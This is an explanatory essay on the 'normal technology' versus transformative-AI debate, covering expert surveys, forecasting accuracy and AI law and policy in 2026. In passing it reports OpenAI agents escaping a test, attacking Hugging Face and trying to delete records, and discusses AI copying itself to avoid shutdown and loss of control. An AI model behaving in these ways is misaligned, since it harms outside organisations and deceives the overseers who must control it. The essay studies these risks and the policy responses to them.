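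This history helps to explain why the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to plan for anything beyond the next stage of AI is an answer to the second question, and no test of a model could refute it. But the origin of a belief does not show whether it is true, and some of the three questions are more philosophical than others. The first matters little for harm, because the agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they were really intelligent. The third can partly be settled by measurement, which economists and METR have begun.

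### What experts expect

Surveys of experts also depend on these assumptions. Fisher and Severini point out that people who already take human-level AI seriously are more likely to answer questions about when it will arrive. Surveying the same panel repeatedly at least shows how opinions change. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

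In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver to compare AI's likely effect by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. The results in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), except for the last row, which is the remainder.

| AI's effect by 2040 is comparable to | Experts' average probability | Superforecasters' average probability |
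|---|---|---|
| The rise of humans (level 10) | 11% | 8.5% |
| Agriculture (level 9) | 24% | 23% |
| Electricity (level 8) | 35% | 34% |
| Credit cards (level 7), or something smaller | 30% | 34.5% |

Among people who had answered the same question in the summer of 2025, the experts' average forecast rose from level 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered electricity's level the most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent. Most people changed their forecasts only a little, but 11 percent of the experts and superforecasters lowered theirs by more than a full level.

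The panel ranked the size of AI's effect and not its cause, so its preference for electricity does not show that the technology-generic framing is right. Electricity needed about four decades to show up in productivity figures, while an effect of that size by 2040 would come only 18 years after ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably find that too fast. The experts also gave a combined 35 percent to agriculture and the rise of humans, comparisons that fit poorly with the view of AI as a normal technology.

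The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI can outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These are forecasts of what the panel will think, and they are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its framing of a similar result in *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error.

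In the ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Participants most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which are fairly familiar dangers. The median expert also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The estimate was 2 percent if AI advances slowly to 2030 and stays an assistant, but 10 percent if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Much of the disagreement about harm therefore comes from disagreement about how capable AI will become.

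A different definition of catastrophe can produce much more alarming numbers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody takes further precautions. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of privacy. The five types the experts considered most severe also mix the two framings, since they include dangerous capabilities in AI systems as well as concentrated power and false information.

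Field surveyed experts to look for patterns in their beliefs. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 answered. Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first regard AI as a "controllable tool". They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second regard advanced AI as an "uncontrollable agent", closer to a new species than to software, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

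These clusters resemble the two framings, but they are loose. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Many experts hold a mixture of the two views. For instance, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

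The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. About 63 percent of all respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That might help, but worry could instead lead to knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field belonged to.

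### Why sceptics and worried experts did not converge

If ignorance caused the disagreement, it should shrink when people study each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Over eight weeks of reading, debating and forecasting, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, reports that neither group changed its forecasts much. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, and many participants did not attribute the change to the arguments.

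The sceptics and the worried group disagreed about timing. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Each group understood the other's case well enough to summarise it. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the worried group.

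The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the continents. By Hesse's test, neither precedent is very strong. Past change was slow partly because of how fast people could think and work, a limit that may not apply to AI. Humans killed mammoths for food, and mammoths did not design, train or test humans as people do AI systems.

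Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average. Questions about economic effects and most measures of AI's abilities were less useful. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. The Hugging Face attack happened three years after the study and might have changed some of their views, although the agents involved never copied themselves out of OpenAI.

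Stalemates like this are common when rivals work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about a third of the scholars from various fields who had tried adversarial collaboration reported that someone's beliefs had changed. A quarter reported no change, and the rest found the question too complicated for a yes or no answer.

### What the rival essayists agreed on

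Similarly, several members of the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and found none. In November the two groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with a first draft by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini.

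Apart from a list of policies, its most important agreement is about strong AGI, which is AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do by computer, faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably switch to other tasks, and when AI speeds up one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck. Both groups agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all, because AI would also be better than people at the tasks they switched to.

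They disagree about whether that will happen. Kokotajlo gave a median date of 2030 for strong AGI, while his colleagues Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave 2035 and 2033. All three dates were later than their estimates in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any company can produce strong AGI in a laboratory. They think AI would have to learn from long experience of the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The essay states that if strong AGI does arrive within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will have failed or stopped being useful. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in July, Narayanan (2026) repeated that the framework holds unless something such as recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break.

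One of the joint forecasts was that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. For mathematics, this forecast failed more than two years early. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The forecast may still hold for chemistry or biology, since a person took part in the second proof and neither result required a laboratory.

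The forecast about jobs has held up much better. In June 2026 the firms in ADP's payroll data still employed more people than when ChatGPT appeared, despite the trouble for young workers. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention from diffusion, which would lead one to expect great advances in the laboratory with little change in employment. But their opponents made the same forecast about jobs and the same mistake about science, so neither result is evidence for one side over the other.

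The events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the idea that everything before strong AGI is normal. The essay described AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that could not work alone for long, and predicted that research would speed up, but not dramatically. But OpenAI's agents spent days attacking Hugging Face without anyone directing them, and METR thinks progress at Anthropic has about doubled. The agents failed at most of what they tried, so they were clearly not strong AGI. The *AI 2027* group had allowed in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives, and that caveat looks sensible. Strong AGI is defined as AI that matches the best humans at virtually everything, so waiting for it would mean starting to worry very late.

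### Whose forecasts did better?

The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he concedes that people who believe it is have the better record on what AI can do. METR measures AI's abilities by how long the software tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. The length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Williams also thinks that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

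One forecaster's success is weak evidence, because people remember the scenarios that came true. A tournament that records everybody's forecasts in advance avoids this problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts had put it at 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

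The same forecasters overestimated green technology. They expected machines to remove hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was about 10,000. So they underestimated AI in particular, not new technology in general.

Experts kept underestimating AI progress after they had reason to know better. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, so luck may have helped. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would reliably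 complete software tasks 3.4 hours long, up from 1.5. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey ended.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. He had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

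*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario takes 16 months. They were grading their own forecast, but an error of four months in sixteen is small compared with giving a 2 percent chance to something that happened.

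This success has been narrow. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario claim by claim and found that the technical forecasts mostly came true, while most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Extrapolating trends works for computing power and test scores but not for elections. Whether AI's harms turn out to be ordinary depends heavily on how companies, voters and governments respond, which the accurate technical forecasts don't cover.

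Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments are only about the speed and scale of what is coming, and leave the believers right about the direction. That concession is smaller than it sounds, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that AI's abilities will keep growing. Much of what they dispute is the speed, which matters because a society can do more to adapt in 40 years than in four.

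In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and how likely they thought a global catastrophe was by 2100. Accuracy over a few years therefore gives little reason to favor high or low estimates of the danger over a century. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that human-level general AI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent.

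## What laws and policies follow from each framing?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows which framing is right. In the 1990s, lawyers had a similar argument about whether the internet needed its own laws.

### The law of the horse

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a talk to a conference on the law of cyberspace, the American federal judge Easterbrook (1996) told his audience that they were wrong to treat the field as a separate subject. Courts hear many cases about horses that kick people or receive bad veterinary care, he said, but a student learns more from studying contracts and negligence in general than from collecting horse cases. He wanted lawyers to work out sound general rules and then apply them to computers. He expected his own knowledge of cyberspace to be out of date in five years, "if not five months", so he favoured rules that would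 be easy to reverse if they proved mistaken.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had been in the audience, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that law is only one of four things that regulate behaviour. The others are social norms, prices, and what he called architecture, meaning the design of a place or a piece of software. For example, the same ban on selling pornography to children worked much better in shops than online, because a shopkeeper could see that a customer was a child and a website in 1999 could not. Legislators could respond by changing the law or by pushing programmers to change the software.

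Lessig's argument applies to AI wherever an old law depends on a limit that AI removes. Laws against fraud work partly because a swindler can write only so many convincing letters a day. If AI writes a million, fraud is still illegal, but the police may not be able to keep up.

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, proposed that a technology is legally exceptional when it requires "a systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to preserve, or if necessary replace, the existing balance of values. One or two new statutes are not enough. Calo thinks railways may have qualified, because they helped make negligence a standard basis for liability. Radio led the United States to create a new federal commission.

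Railways and radio are both normal technologies in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and both led to new laws and regulators. So someone can accept the technology-generic framing and still want new laws or a new regulator for AI. Calo expected robots to improve in fairly unremarkable ways, but thought they might need a federal commission.

One of his reasons was that robots might do harm that nobody could have foreseen. Victims who sue for negligence usually have to show that the harm was foreseeable, so victims of such robots could go without compensation. For AI agents, this problem should shrink as companies report more incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer can hardly argue that nobody could have expected an agent to escape from a test. Courts generally require only that a company could have foreseen that kind of harm, not every step that led to it.

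In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) sides with Easterbrook. He argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established companies and soon goes out of date. He would rely on the common law, the general principles that judges develop case by case. One advantage is that judges can wait to see what harm a technology does. But steamboat passengers could sue long before 1852, and boilers kept exploding until inspectors tested them. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, so a company worth $10 billion loses no more by causing $1 trillion of damage than by causing $10 billion.

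### Old law and new law in 2026

Legislators and regulators are trying both approaches at once.

| Law or inquiry | Written for AI? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission inquiries | No | Under way |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, but it covers AI | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Rules for general-purpose models apply; negotiators have agreed to postpone most rules for high-risk uses |
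| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Before Congress; not law |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). A day earlier, technology executives had signed an accord at the White House promising to regulate themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). In October, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, Axios reported (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026).

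The FTC is relying on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that dates from 1938. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The ban would suit a case against a company that advertised its model as safe while hiding evidence that it was not. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less naturally, because the immediate victim was another company rather than an OpenAI customer.

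The EU's revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Proving a defect would be hard with a neural network that even its developers cannot fully explain, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely. European legislators have adapted a general law to one of AI's unusual features without writing a separate liability law for AI.

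The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help the self-employed baker whose loan application the bank's AI agent rejected. A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. Developers of poorly understood models may often rely on this defence.

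The EU AI Act would help the baker more, because it classes assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires developers of such systems to check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains how the Act divides these duties among the companies involved. A customer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider. A bank that adapted a general chatbot to assess loan applicants could therefore become responsible for much more than its own use of the product. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027.

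The EU AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which are stricter for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These rules are closer to the AI-specific framing because they apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

California's SB 53 goes further in this direction. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, protects employees who report dangers, and makes companies report certain incidents to the state within 15 days. Its definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. But a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under a clause on models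 that deceive their developers, since some of the agents tried to delete records, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law covers a new kind of cause, but its reporting threshold is so high that companies might not have to report an early warning.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason gives its main objection in the title of a November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. A ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, so lawmakers have to define the danger by earlier signs, which harmless systems may share.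 Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This ban would be easier to justify but not much easier to define, since AI already helps with most AI research.

People who prefer the technology-generic framing usually want laws about particular harms. In an article for CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, the consultant Brian Williamson argued that if AI makes mass surveillance cheap, the remedy may be a surveillance law that applies whether or not anyone uses AI. Ali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* takes the same approach to monopoly. It compares Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which control about two-thirds of cloud computing, with the railways that once carried 90 percent of America's coal. Governments made the railways charge regulated prices, and could make cloud companies treat competing AI developers equally.

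These proposals address harms that a ban on superintelligence would not, but they do little about a model that escapes from a test before deployment.

### Does having many uses excuse the maker?

AI companies sometimes answer complaints by saying that they make a general-purpose technology and cannot be responsible for everything people do with it. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find this puzzling, because it isn't obvious why a product's good uses should cancel its maker's responsibility for the bad ones. They conclude that the excuse is persuasive only in some circumstances, identify six factors that explain which ones, and use those factors to assess generative AI.

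American courts have made a similar distinction. In 1984 the Supreme Court decided that Sony was not liable for customers who copied films illegally on its video recorders, because the machines had substantial legal uses. In 2005 it decided that the file-sharing company Grokster could be liable, even though people could also share files legally, because the company had encouraged users to break the law.

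Sony also didn't know what its customers were recording and couldn't stop them. The comparison with Sony is weaker for a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers, because it can monitor requests and close a user's account. The comparison is stronger for a company that has released a model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't see what they do with them. But the company knew this when it released the weights, and courts could reasonably expect it to have done more testing beforehand.

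In the worst incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI itself was running them for a purpose it had chosen, so the excuse that a customer misused the product does not apply. Lawfare describes American lawsuits over social media in which some courts have held platforms responsible for leaving out safety features, even though users' own behaviour contributed to the harm. A developer whose agents cause damage during its own tests has a much weaker case than those platforms for blaming somebody else.

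### Building resilience

Resilience is a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor make it their main defence against catastrophic risks. They developed the idea in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The piece was a reply to Thompson, who had concluded that AI was abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation.

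They use three features to judge how extraordinary a government's action is:

- It restricts people because of a harm that has not yet happened.
- It restricts people who would not be directly responsible for the harm.
- It avoids the normal democratic process, for example through an emergency order.

An action with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Testing models before release under voluntary agreements needs fairly little, while requiring a licence for every new model would need much more.

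Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of resilience is computer security. When worms began to spread through the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies improved browsers, paid people who reported flaws and fixed them faster. Security researchers also used "fuzzers", programs that feed random input into software until something breaks, to find far more flaws than a person could. Attackers could use fuzzers as well, but defenders knew their own systems better. Against biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor favor stricter screening of synthetic biology orders, in addition to guarding dangerous materials. Screening would help whether the attacker had used AI, a textbook or a university education.

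The security example is a good precedent, but it depends on defenders acting on what they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a review of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found in other people's software. The company had marked 217 as fixed and reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. AI can find flaws much faster than volunteers and small companies can repair them, and an attacker with a similar model could exploit any that remain unrepaired.

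Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended, and that the US government is poor at the patient coordination that resilience requires. They suspect this is why restrictions on a few AI companies look attractive, since an executive order is quicker than persuading thousands of hospitals to update their computers. But they expect restrictions to keep dangerous abilities from spreading widely for only a few months, because competitors soon catch up. Governments that don't use those months to strengthen their defences will be no safer afterwards.

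This is their best argument for resilience against misuse. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a hospital's security software may not stop an AI system far more capable than the people who designed the software.

### Slowing development

The alternative is to limit how fast companies make AI more capable. In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet, the Associated Press reported. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and would wait 14 days before using each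 new frontier model for capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors are continuing their work. One company can gain little time by acting alone, but the announcement still has some value as a precedent because it shows that a leading company can delay a model without an accident forcing it to.

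The AI Futures Project wants governments to enforce a much longer slowdown. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what the group thinks should happen, and Kokotajlo explained it on a podcast summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. The plan has four principles:

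1. Buy time by keeping AI research at a steadier pace.
2. Make companies publish how they train models and what values they give them.
3. Spread AI widely, so that no company or country has a monopoly.
4. Keep the progress reversible.

The last principle deals with the chips that the world keeps making during any pause. If the agreement collapsed, companies could race with ten or even 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped. Plan A therefore requires the countries to destroy data centres built after the agreement if it breaks down.

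Each government would regulate its own companies, and the other governments would check that it did. Kokotajlo's group thinks this is feasible because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. It estimates that the monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and add at most about 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project could still use smuggled chips, but the group expects it to fall behind projects that operate openly.

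Even with this slowdown, AI in the scenario reaches the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work. Governments pay everyone a dividend. Narayanan and Kapoor would still regard this pace as extremely fast.

Kokotajlo's group gives such a plan a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it happens. He accepts those odds because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Anyone who expects current AI to remain a normal technology would, by supporting the plan, accept enormous restrictions to solve a problem that might not exist.

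### When does precaution pay?

A simple calculation shows what this choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that AI is not a normal technology. Suppose a precaution costs *C* if AI is normal and averts a loss *L* if it is not. The precaution is worthwhile if its expected gain is larger than its expected cost:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Rearranging gives a threshold:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

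Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-year delay would cost the world $2 trillion in lost growth and late medicines. If AI is not normal, the delay would also reduce the chance of a $200 trillion catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent, an expected benefit of $10 trillion (5 percent of $200 trillion). Subtracting the $2 trillion cost gives an *L* of $8 trillion. The threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20 percent. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI is not normal should support the delay, and someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent should oppose it.

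The result depends heavily on how well the precaution works. If the delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, it would avert $2 trillion of expected loss, which is no more than it would cost. A person can therefore be very frightened of AI and still reject a particular precaution. Using an almost unlimited value for *L*, as people sometimes do for human extinction, is also risky. The threshold then falls close to zero, and nearly any measure with some chance of helping looks worthwhile, including measures that contradict each other. Good could have used the same reasoning to argue for building an ultraintelligent machine as soon as possible, since he thought human survival depended on it.

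In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. If only a few licensed companies may build advanced AI, those companies gain power over everyone else, and a flaw in one model can affect most of the economy. The government also gains power over what people may research and publish.

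Let *R* be the harm from this added risk. If the risk arises only when AI is normal, *C* increases by *R*. If it arises in both cases, *L* also decreases by *R*, and the threshold becomes (*C* + *R*) ÷ (*C* + *L*).

| Added risk from concentrating control | Probability above which the delay pays |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| $3 trillion, only if AI is normal | 38% |
| $3 trillion in either case | 50% |
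| $8 trillion in either case | The delay never pays |

So the objection can change the answer without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. But the size of *R* depends on the precaution and on what would happen without it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the US government's attempt in the 1990s to control encryption software as a warning. The government restricted exports, proposed giving itself a way into private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations removed most of these restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. The episode supports their claim that governments overreach, though it also shows that a democracy can withdraw such powers.

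Plan A tries to keep *R* small by making companies publish their research and letting others catch up. Kokotajlo fears concentrated power too, and expects an unregulated race to leave one company or government far ahead. If he is right, a well-designed slowdown would reduce concentration, making *R* negative and lowering the threshold below 20 percent. But if governments used the monitoring system to favour their own companies or silence critics, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right.

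A single probability also hides several separate questions. In a September strategy paper, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND identifies five: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. RAND recommends spending money now to keep different strategies available. The advice resembles Easterbrook's preference for rules that are easy to reverse, though he wanted governments to do much less.

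Some measures are worth their cost even if *p* is zero, so they need no threshold. Better security in hospitals stops ordinary criminals, so it may pay for itself whether or not AI is a normal technology. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists proposals meant to be worthwhile in either case. It responds to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" development.

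### What both camps accept

Measures of this kind also make up most of the policy agreement between the *AI 2027* group and Narayanan and Kapoor. Despite their different forecasts, their joint essay of November 2025 in Asterisk supports the following:

- **Research on alignment:** it remains an unsolved problem, and tests will often miss failures.
- **Controls that do not depend on alignment:** people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
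- **Human control of critical systems:** current AI should not run data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decision-making by itself.
- **Openness:** developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain why they think their systems are safe. Independent auditors should test the systems during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
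- **Government expertise:** officials need to be able to evaluate models and coordinate defences.
- **Useful diffusion:** wider use of AI is generally good, partly because it helps people learn about the technology and defend themselves.
- **Watching for secret acceleration:** rapid improvement in AI that a company hid from the public could be catastrophic, so governments should look out for it.

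Most of these measures can be adopted without deciding whether AI resembles electricity. An audit, for example, can reveal both careless security and a model with an aim its developers did not intend. Yet by May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action even on the proposals that both sides supported. California's SB 53 introduced some of them, including published safety plans and whistleblower protection, but it does not require independent audits.

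The two groups still disagree about whether such controls would work on superhuman AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues can also imagine handing important decisions to AI one day, once it has been rigorously proven safe.

Openness may also conflict with slowing development. Both groups want information about AI capabilities to reach the public quickly, but Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping its competitors. Plan A avoids this conflict by limiting everyone's speed before requiring companies to publish their methods. Without such an agreement, governments could let independent auditors see the evidence confidentially, but the public would then have to trust the auditors' conclusions.
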